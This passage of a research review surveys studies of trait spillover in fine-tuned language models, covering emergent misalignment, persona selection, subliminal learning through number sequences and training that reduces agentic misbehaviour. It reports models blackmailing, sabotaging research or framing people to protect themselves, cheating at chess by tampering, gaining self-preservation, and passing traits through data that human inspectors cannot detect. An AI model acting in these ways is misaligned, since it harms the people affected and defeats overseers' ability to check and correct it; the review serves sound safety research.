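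### Fifty demonstrations of each trait

Both results concern traits that are plainly good or bad. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured spillover among 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, honesty combined with humility, and willingness to take risks. They trained three models on 50 demonstrations of each trait, then scored every trained model on all 24. They also induced the traits by instructing a model, showing it examples in the prompt, or rewarding the trait through reinforcement learning.

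They define the spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ as

$$S(A\to B)=z_B(\text{after training on }A)-z_B(\text{before}).$$

Here $z_B$ is the model's average score for trait $B$, converted from a judge's 0-to-100 rating to log odds so that changes near the ends of the scale aren't compressed. The unit is one standard deviation, so a spillover of 0.5 is half the usual spread in scores for that trait.

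Across all four methods, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the intended one, and they moved further when training changed the intended trait more. Hunter and colleagues then tried to predict which traits would move after fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the result, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
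|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | about 0.24 |
| The spillover in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

The human correlations are the most informative for anyone hoping a model will fill in missing values sensibly. In people, certain traits tend to occur together. For example, narcissists tend to seek power, and honest, humble people tend not to be spiteful. If models had absorbed these patterns from human writing, human psychology should predict spillover well. Hunter and colleagues had Claude turn the research on human personality into a full set of predictions, but these matched the models' results only weakly, at 0.32. The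 three models' results agreed with each other at only about 0.69, so even a perfect theory would not have reached 1.

Some predictions were almost exactly right. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, against a prediction of 0.60. But training on narcissism barely changed honesty and humility, although the correlation between these traits in humans is the same in both directions.

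Fine-tuning on cooperation lowered agreeableness and concern for the user by 0.52 each, although human psychology would lead us to expect a more cooperative model to be more agreeable and caring. It also raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training on other harmless-looking traits had unwelcome effects too. Training a model to claim that it was sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56.

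Part of the cooperation result is probably not specific to cooperation. In one of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B, training on the other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.56, so almost any training had some of this effect. Hunter and colleagues call such general movement drift. Even fine-tuning on answers meant to show no particular trait raised compliance by 0.15. They also acknowledge that it is hard to write an answer that shows only one trait, so some apparent spillover may come from a second trait that the demonstrations displayed. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

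### Choosing among characters

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed the persona selection model in 2026 to explain results like these. As Hunter and colleagues describe it, a language model learns during pretraining to write as many different characters, or personas, and later training narrows down which of them the assistant is. Stated as Bayes' rule, this is

$$P(\text{persona}\mid\text{demonstrations})\;\propto\;P(\text{demonstrations}\mid\text{persona})\,P(\text{persona}).$$

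This is the same calculation as the one about kindness and honesty, but with characters in place of pairs of traits. A character who leaves security holes in a stranger's code is more likely than most to approve of crime, so demonstrations of such code raise the probability of approving of crime. When the same code appears in a security course, it could just as easily have come from an ordinary teacher, so that probability hardly changes.

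Del Pinal and colleagues consider their experiment evidence for this account. If training had only strengthened a general "good assistant" character, the four constitutions should have produced similar outlooks, but the outlooks were distinct, and the consequentialist and deontological models moved in opposite directions. The stated reasons weaken this argument, however, because a model could learn to repeat a theory without becoming a character who believes it.

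Taken literally, Bayes' rule also predicts too much misalignment. Suppose a malicious programmer is only 1 percent more likely than a careless one to write each example of insecure code. Over 6,000 examples, the odds in favor of the malicious programmer grow by a factor of $1.01^{6000}$, or about $10^{26}$, so the model should almost always play the malicious one. Yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most a fifth of the questions. Either training stops well short of settling on one character, or it settles on one that answers most questions harmlessly.

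Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from complete. They found three groups of traits that tend to move together in all three models and that partly resemble human personality. One group includes narcissism, seeking power and claiming to be superintelligent. But the spillover from fine-tuning correlated at only 0.42 with the spillover from reinforcement learning on the same trait, and the theory doesn't explain why the method should matter. A defender could reply that the two methods provide different evidence, because a demonstration contains everything its author did, including tone and length, while a reward concerns only the trait being scored. That would explain some difference, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since any unexpected spillover could then reflect some unnoticed feature of the examples.

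### Removing a shared subspace

Another approach is to look for the part of the model responsible for the change. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A subspace is a small set of directions in which those numbers can vary. Nadaf looked for a subspace that might correspond to a persona in a model that had not yet been trained to misbehave.

Nadaf had a model write an answer under neutral instructions, then process that answer twice, once after being told the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after being told the speaker was careful. The words were the same, so any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and reduced the differences in each field to four directions. The subspaces for the different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones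 would, and they were mostly distinct from the directions for writing style.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the shared subspace from the activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell to zero, from 27.7 percent without the removal. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment that grew with the size of the addition and reached 45.4 percent.

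This is strong evidence that the subspace is involved in the behavior, but the intervention did not separate the narrow lesson from its broad consequences. The fine-tuned model normally gave its learned bad advice 90 percent of the time, and with the subspace removed it never did. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all, in which case there was no lesson to generalize. Nadaf notes that giving reckless advice in one field may itself be part of the disposition.

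The timing of the intervention also mattered. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was writing its answers, eliminated just 36 percent of the misalignment. Either the trained model had other ways of producing it, or the later intervention was weaker.

The experiment also does not establish that the persona came from pretraining. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, and that training could have created or sharpened it.

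### Similarity and forgetting

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, that training on bad advice affects other questions to the extent that they resemble the training data. The researchers collected 822 real chatbot questions that could have a harmful answer, and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each question was from the average training question. After fine-tuning, the questions nearest to the training data got the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from each model's best layer. Still, the pattern held across many layers and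 was almost absent before fine-tuning.

The form of the training data also mattered. Most test questions ask for advice or opinions. When Mingxuan Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that returned the same advice, training on the code caused much less misalignment. Across all their datasets and models, the code versions were on average about half as effective at causing misalignment as the advice versions.

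Mingxuan Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were simply told to be evil. The instructed models gave more harmful answers overall, and harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the training data. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona. That seems right for a persona that takes over completely. The comparison is weaker evidence against a persona that appears only in some contexts, because an instruction applies equally to every question and training examples may not.

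Nadaf found that three models trained on different kinds of bad advice had changed in nearly the same direction, but this similarity may not extend to other kinds of training data. In the open-weight model Olmo, Mingxuan Li and colleagues found similar directions for bad medical and financial advice, but unrelated directions for bad medical advice and insecure code. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model lowered misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent. If a single internal persona were behind every case, removing either direction should have lowered misalignment.

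Fine-tuning can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. Most of these experiments begin with a model already trained to behave safely, and new training of any kind may weaken that behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained some models on the most downvoted answer to each question from a chemistry question-and-answer website, and others on the most upvoted answer to the same questions. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The upvoted answers seem unlikely to have suggested an evil character, so forgetting may explain some of the misalignment.

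Hunter and colleagues' findings on drift also support this. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on nearly anything moved it part of the way back toward its base version, the one without chat training. Across the 24 traits, the model's average change correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions.

But forgetting can't explain how narrow training made Mistral-7B safer, because that model had no safety training to forget. Similarity alone doesn't explain Del Pinal and colleagues' results either. They used the same harassment requests for all four constitutions, so each test question was the same distance from the training questions for all four models. The models still developed different outlooks, which must have come from the answers they were trained on. Distance may predict which questions the training affects, while the content of the demonstrations, together with what the model already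 associates with it, determines what the model learns. On that view, the similarity and persona explanations are compatible. Domingues and colleagues describe the explanations as still contested, partly because each rests on different models and datasets.

### Predicting how far a trait will spread

Spillover within a single trait follows a simpler pattern than spillover between traits. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings. For each pair of subjects, the two rates fell close to a single line after a standard transformation:

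$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the matching point on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the rate on the new subject rises with the rate on the trained one. If $\alpha$ is −1 and $\beta$ is 0.8, a model whose medical advice is unsafe 50 percent of the time will give unsafe advice on the new subject 16 percent of the time. When 90 percent of its medical advice is unsafe, 51 percent of its advice on the new subject will be unsafe.

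For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97 percent of the variation across models and settings. On models not used to fit it, the line accounted for a median of 67 percent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 percent for excessive flattery of the user. Models flattered users about as often on a new subject as on the one they were trained on.

Common ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as limiting the size of the changes, reduced the spread of unsafe advice only by making the model learn less of it, so models moved along the line without changing its slope. Changing which layers could learn did change the slope. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. The demonstrations were the same in both cases, so how far the trained behavior spreads depends partly on the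 training procedure.

Fitting such a line requires measuring several trained models on the new subject. To predict an undisplayed value this way, researchers first have to think of the value and build a test for it.

A test that combines many traits into one number may also miss it. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions from the subject a model had trained on. For each behavior, they report the change as a share of the largest possible increase:

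$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behavior. A rise from 60 to 80 percent therefore counts as 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100 percent.

The average change ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of this variation may be an artifact. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes, and the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's network unchanged. When the researchers trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, misbehavior hardly increased, which shows that the bad answers in the training data caused the increase.

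They measured each behavior separately and found changes that the eight questions from the original study did not detect. Models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to those questions, yet their discrimination had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. A developer who saw only the overall score would know roughly how much a model had changed, but not which of its values had changed.

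### When the demonstrators held the value

When training on one trait also instills another value, the demonstrators may or may not have held that value. Suppose two clerks are equally patient with customers in a shop where telling the truth is always more profitable than lying. One is honest, and the other would lie if it were more profitable. If their records are identical, a system trained on either set will turn out the same. Suppose it turns out honest because patient people were usually honest in its earlier training text. It then has a value that the first clerk held and the second lacked, whichever clerk's records it was trained on.

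The clerk's honesty did not cause the system's honesty in either case. The system will match its demonstrator as often as the link between patience and honesty holds among people like that demonstrator. If four out of five patient clerks are honest, the system will match about four out of five of them. A match is likely if the demonstrators are typical and the link is real, but not if either condition fails.

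In Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment, the same model, following the same constitutions, wrote the demonstrations for both the narrow and the broad training, so we can check what the demonstrators would have done outside the narrow data. The broad demonstrations included answers to requests about weapons and misinformation. The narrow models never saw these answers, but they moved toward the behavior that the answers were written to teach. The demonstrators therefore had a value that the narrow data did not show in those areas, at least while following their constitutions.

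The chemistry answers are probably a case of the opposite. The people who wrote them, especially the writers of the most upvoted ones, were mostly trying to explain chemistry. Nothing suggests that they held the harmful attitudes that appeared in the trained models. Those attitudes came from the model and the training process, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to the demonstrators.

The correlation of 0.32 means that the links between traits in models only loosely match those in people. Training a model on a human demonstrator's behavior and seeing what else changes is therefore generally an unreliable way to learn that person's undisplayed traits. Someone who used this method would conclude from the cooperation result that cooperative people tend to be punitive and willing to help with harmful requests.

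The match can be closer when the demonstrator is another language model. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a small Llama model on answers that three other models wrote without being told to show any particular trait. They compared the changes in Llama with the differences between Llama and the model that wrote its data. The correlation was 0.90 when the writer was Qwen3-8B and 0.71 when it was GPT-4.1 mini. With Nemotron-120B as the writer, it was 0.38, no better than chance. In the first two cases, the traits Llama acquired depended on which model wrote its demonstrations. The answers may have displayed many of those traits openly, since ordinary replies contain many small signs of caution, warmth or confidence. Llama could therefore have learned them by imitation.

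## Traits passed on through data that shows no sign of them

Llama may have picked up another model's caution or warmth from the wording of that model's answers. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can take on another model's trait by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote, which wording can't explain. They called this subliminal learning.

The experiment starts with researchers giving a trait to a model, the teacher, usually through a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. They had it continue number sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model that was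 not given the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it for its favorite animal. They repeated this with other animals. When the teacher was told it loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 to 50 percent at the best setting they tried with the model's default system prompt.

### A trace that readers can't see

The teacher would have written different numbers without its instruction, so its love of cats did affect the record. But the effect is only statistical, and nobody could recognize the trait by reading "412, 533, 654", so the record doesn't display it.

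In theory, the trace is enough to identify the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, keep the model fixed and measure how well it predicts the teacher's numbers under different system prompts. If $s^*$ is the prompt the teacher had, the expected loss under any other prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big),$$

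where $x$ is a request for numbers and $p$ gives the probability of each answer. The last term measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are the same. With unlimited data, no prompt can therefore beat the true one, and Hu and colleagues prove that under mild conditions no other prompt can tie with it. The proof assumes that nobody filtered the answers and that the observer has the teacher's original model.

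Someone can recover the teacher's love of cats from a record that doesn't display it, whereas Velleman's second shopkeeper left a record that displayed a value nobody could recover from it.

Hu and colleagues also built a practical version of this search. They put 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the system prompt would go, tuned them until the model predicted the data well, and then asked the model to state its system prompt. They built the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predicted the data. In 20 runs on data from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

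Software can find the cats by measuring how a particular model reacts to the numbers. But in another of the tests, GPT-5.4-mini saw examples of the data, along with its own earlier guesses and their scores, and never named the animal in 20 runs. Its best guess on the cat data was a prompt for a solver of numeric puzzles. So it seems better to reserve "displayed" for what a reader can find in the records themselves. A developer who checked the examples by eye would remove displayed values but leave the traces.

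### When the student doesn't learn it

Hu and colleagues repeated the search with four models, each serving as both teacher and student. Two Llama models hardly changed after training on the numbers, yet the search still identified the teacher's preferred animal from their data. The training method was part of the reason these models didn't acquire the preference. They began to pick it up when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing.

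Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations, on average, in a particular direction. When researchers add such a shift to a model's activations directly, it is called a steering vector. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that when the method worked, fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Adding the student's shift to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on the numbers made it favor the animal, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the effect. When they blocked the shift in the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers learned almost nothing about the animal.

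Students also learned random directions that correspond to no trait, so a shift doesn't have to represent a trait for a student to copy it. But for four of the 16 animals, adding the teacher's shift to an untrained model did not make it name the animal, and none of these four preferences passed to a student.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits how complex it can be. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at high and low ones, and absent under full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning.

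The forum post *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right* reports experiments that contradict the view that the effect is merely a LoRA artifact. With the size of the training steps adjusted for each rank, models trained at low ranks learned the trait from 10,000 examples. Higher ranks needed more examples, and full fine-tuning came close to the same results only as the number neared a million. Forty passes through 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes through 25,800, so repeating examples was a poor substitute for adding new ones. The fine-tuning method appears to determine how much data the effect requires.

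Nief and colleagues also found that one student's preference for wolves depended largely on its system prompt, which makes the preference closer to a habit than to a value. The student had trained under a prompt that introduced it as Qwen, and it mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about animals. When they removed that line before asking, it mentioned wolves in 13 percent. They traced most of the effect to what the model computed at the word "Qwen".

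### From owls to cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on a tendency to cheat, a more serious trait than a favorite animal. Their teacher model played chess against a computer opponent that it could beat only by tampering with the game. They steered the teacher with a cheating vector until it won 91 percent of its games, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. Students of teachers without the vector tried to cheat in at most 7 percent, so training on number sequences alone did not explain the increase.

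However, Dubiński and colleagues trained these students on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities contain more information than a demonstration, which leaves out the likely tokens the teacher didn't produce.

Their other experiments show how much the teacher's probabilities help. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the probabilities for 90,000 number sequences answered such prompts in French 23.5 percent of the time, and never did so for men's names. A student trained only on the chosen numbers needed 4.5 million sequences and peaked at 17 percent. On the harder task of predicting the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a student without the probabilities learned the format of the answers but nothing about their content. But training on ordinary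 written answers to unrelated questions raised a model's accuracy at counting letters, which it could already do to some extent, from 27 to 44 percent.

So plain demonstrations can carry hidden traits, but they do it less efficiently, and the evidence for cheating doesn't cover them.

### The wrong trait, or only its subject

A student may also learn something close to the teacher's trait rather than the trait itself. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) describes a teacher that loved emerald and raised its student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". The paper tested 30 traits in each of 30 conditions, and in 678 of the 900 cases some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, a trait from the same group, such as a similar color, gained more. As with spillover between visible traits, this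 means that the student's existing associations affect what it learns. A student trained on an honest teacher's data might become blunt or formal instead of honest.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) started with a model that processes both text and images and trained students from it on number sequences alone. The students' internal representations of unrelated pictures, such as clouds, moved toward their representations of the teacher's favorite thing. The researchers then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a student of a teacher that preferred cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 9 percentage points more often. The effect also appeared after full fine-tuning, which is further evidence against the LoRA explanation. Preferences for colors and art styles also shifted the representations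 but hardly affected the generated images.

Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. Asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model. The students had picked up the teacher's interest in cats but mostly not its dislike of them. The teacher's attitude did matter for the color crimson, which students named as a favorite in 65 percent of answers if the teacher loved it and 3 percent if the teacher hated it.

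This is a serious limitation for values, because a value is an attitude, not a subject. A student whose teacher despises honesty might come to talk about honesty as much as a student whose teacher prizes it. OpenAI suspected something similar when stories about good and bad AI systems had nearly the same effect on a model's behavior. But the attitude isn't always lost. Amjith and colleagues ranked English words by how strongly a student's changed parameters promote them, and in one version of this test "disgusting" came first for all 19 students whose teachers hated something. Some of the dislike had evidently reached the parameters even when the answers didn't show it.

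### Teachers with different weights

Number sequences generally pass on a trait only if the teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on answers from the Qwen model that was good at counting letters. Nemotron then counted letters with 9.5 percent accuracy, compared with 9.3 percent for a control. It was able to learn the skill, since it reached 81 percent when trained on the task itself.

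Blank and colleagues' account explains why a trait fails to pass between models with different parameters. Loving cats changes which numbers a model prefers through accidents of that model's parameters. A student with the same parameters has the same link between cats and numbers, so learning the numbers moves it toward loving cats. A model with different parameters lacks that link. Blank and colleagues found that a model's cat direction, or its direction for another trait, helped predict that model's own number sequences much more reliably than a different model's.

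Other kinds of data do carry traits between families. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with existing preference data, in which each question $p$ has a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. They score each pair by how much a trait instruction $s$ strengthens a model's preference for the first answer:

$$w=\log\frac{P(r^+\mid p,s)}{P(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}.$$

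Most pairs are not about the trait, but each correlates slightly with it. Keeping the highest-scoring pairs makes these correlations add up. Hu and colleagues used this method to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for flattering users or for malice. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait in the model used for scoring and in four unrelated models.

The forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a related result with normal-looking answers to open-ended questions. One model wrote the answers while favoring something, such as the United Kingdom or Stalin, and filters removed the recognizable references to it. Models from other families trained on these answers still took on the preference, although some trained on the Stalin data came to admire Lenin instead. A commenter on the post distinguishes effects that rely on real-world associations, such as tweed with Britain,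 which any model trained on broad text may have learned, from effects that rely on links found only inside one model, such as between cats and certain numbers.

### Human demonstrators

People share no weights with a language model, so they cannot pass traits to it through a purely internal link. Even if a clerk's love of cats affected which numbers the clerk typed at random, a model would have no basis for connecting those numbers with cats. A human trait could reach a student model only if the trait changed what the person wrote and the model's earlier training had connected that change with the trait. For example, honest clerks might use more qualifications, and a model might have learned that association from other honest people's writing.

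Aden-Ali and colleagues' results make this plausible, because their method relies on weak associations that several model families share. Some of the text may even come from people. *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right* gives answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange as an example of suitable data. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe such training as bringing out tendencies the model already has, and a model trained on a wide range of text will have some tendency toward almost any human value.

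But much of the effect comes from the selection. Hu and colleagues kept about 3.4 percent of the pairs. If the scores followed a bell curve, the selected pairs would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. A clerk's honesty affects every sale slightly rather than selecting the most revealing ones. If it moved the average by a hundredth of a standard deviation, its influence on the student would be about 220 times weaker per example. None of these experiments started with a trait that a person held, so we can't tell from them how large the real shift is.

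## Demonstrating reasons along with actions

A clerk could pass on a value by explaining their reasons instead of leaving only faint statistical traces of it. Suppose the sales records include remarks such as "Yes, it's waterproof, and I'd tell you if it weren't." The remark is part of the demonstration, and it displays honesty if a greedy clerk would have written something different.

Whether such a remark is evidence of honesty depends on how often greedy clerks make it. If honest clerks make it in 40 percent of sales and greedy clerks in 20 percent, each remark is two-to-one evidence of honesty. But a greedy clerk who has noticed that reassurance sells coats will make the remark just as often, and then it is no better evidence than the truthful answer was. Stated reasons can therefore display a value that the actions don't, but only if people without the value would give different reasons.

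A system trained on the records could learn the stated reason whether or not the clerk meant it.

### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three tests. In these tests the model works as an agent and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to protect itself or reach its goal. It did so 22 percent of the time on average. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, keeping only those in which the assistant did not misbehave. Training on them lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

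This is a small change for so many correct examples of nearly the same situation. One likely reason is that the model wrote the responses itself. It already behaved well in most cases, so training mostly repeated what it would have written anyway. Another is that some responses ignored the chance to misbehave. Those responses don't display scruples, because an assistant that never noticed the chance would produce the same transcript as one that noticed it and had scruples.

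Kutasov and colleagues then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the new model was trained only on the responses. These were more likely to discuss the model's ethics and values. Training on them cut misbehavior to about 3 percent, and enlarging the set from 29 million to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 percent. The researchers had turned off the private reasoning that Claude can do before it answers, so the reasoning here is the explanation that a user can read.

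Both versions of the demonstrations contain ethical reasoning, but those written with the extra instruction contain more. In a printed example without the instruction, an assistant that inspects ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity". In the example with the instruction, the assistant lists its obligations and looks for a proper channel for its complaint. The instruction may also have changed the actions the assistant chose in place of misbehaving, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the added reasons.

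### Advice to people in dilemmas

A set of examples with only 3 million tokens did as well as the 85 million tokens. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight.

In one example, the person in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid asks Claude about a rule that automatic defenses need human approval if they might affect more than 10 percent of the network. The rule dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and the user wants to know what the new limit should be. Claude declines to name a number because the decision belongs with people who know the grid and are accountable for it, and suggests ways to make approval faster.

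An assistant with no regard for human oversight would probably have picked a number, so the advice displays that regard. But the assistant sacrificed nothing by giving the advice, whereas the blackmail test puts the model in a new kind of situation, where it has to accept its own shutdown. The advice set is therefore better evidence that training instilled a value than the sets that imitated the test. The model trained on the advice set also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior.

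To make the set, Claude drew principles from its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. It invented scenarios to test each principle, then wrote and revised a user's message for each scenario. It answered each message with an added instruction to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then read the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better.

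Without the revision of the users' messages, the misbehavior rate was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that the dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. The 19 percent result fits that hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a rewrite can improve the advice as well as the reasons.

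Hidden traces of the kind found in number sequences are an unlikely explanation. The answers that skipped the rewrite had little effect, even though they also came from Sonnet 4 under an instruction about the constitution and the student shared Sonnet 4's weights.

In some experiments, the team trained on documents instead of demonstrations. Texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This is another case where documents explained values before fine-tuning. The distinction between documents and demonstrations is less clear for the stories, because they narrate a character's reasons along with its actions.

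### A rule about boxes

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied the effect with a behavior that is easy to count. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 150 elementary mathematics problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box. The examples fit "box answers in mathematics" and "box every answer" equally well. The researchers then asked the model about gifts, food, facts and other subjects.

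In some versions, each training solution began with an extra sentence. In one of these, the sentence stated a general rule that the writer always puts the final answer in a box. The sentences in the other versions didn't mention boxes.

| Sentence at the start of each training solution | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Various fillers | 21.5–24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
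| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| The boxing rule | 94.5% |
| The boxing rule, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

De la Fuente and Conmy call the rule a minimal stand-in for a reason. It gives no purpose for the boxes, but it does specify how far the behavior extends. The clerk's records leave that open, because they are consistent with both "truthful always" and "truthful when it pays".

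They cannot explain the 62.5 percent. They suggest that the word "problems" may lead the model to treat a question about gifts as an exercise that needs a formatted answer. The shared opening may also matter. If the model starts its answer about gifts with the same sentence as its mathematics solutions, the rest may follow the same pattern. That would explain why every filler helped somewhat, but not why some helped three times as much as others. Whatever the cause, a good part of the effect of adding a reason may not depend on what the reason means.

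### Narrowing the value or continuing the text

Results like these have two possible explanations. The stated reason may identify which of several possible values the demonstrator is acting on, which narrows down what the learner should learn. Alternatively, the learner may pick up the habit of writing the reason and then continue consistently with it.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, built the first reading into a method for robots. A person demonstrates a movement and adds an instruction $\ell$, such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks each feature $j$ of the scene as relevant ($m_j=1$) or irrelevant ($m_j=0$). Training then adds a penalty to the usual IRL loss:

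$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}}+\mu\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_j(1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\big|.$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the situation $s$ with feature $j$ randomly altered, $r$ is the inferred reward, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies whenever altering an irrelevant feature changes the reward. The method performed up to 15 percent better than earlier ones that combined language with demonstrations, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

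The clerk's ordinary sales showed only that $w_h+w_p$ is about 2. If the clerk had added "because it's true," the remark would have marked profit as irrelevant. The weight on profit would then be 0 and the weight on honesty 2, so the learner would expect the clerk to be honest about leaking coats too. Like the questions that Merker and colleagues' robot asked its teachers, the remark provides information missing from the behavior.

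A learner can also use explanations to narrow down which feature matters, without anyone building in a way to do so. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for picking the odd one out from a group of objects. During training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and another in texture. Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by color. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature, such as texture, chose by that feature more than 85 percent of the time.

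The second reading cannot account for this because the agents had no text to continue. They produced explanations through a separate output that didn't feed into their choices. But they learned from rewards rather than demonstrations, and a preference for texture is very different from a value.

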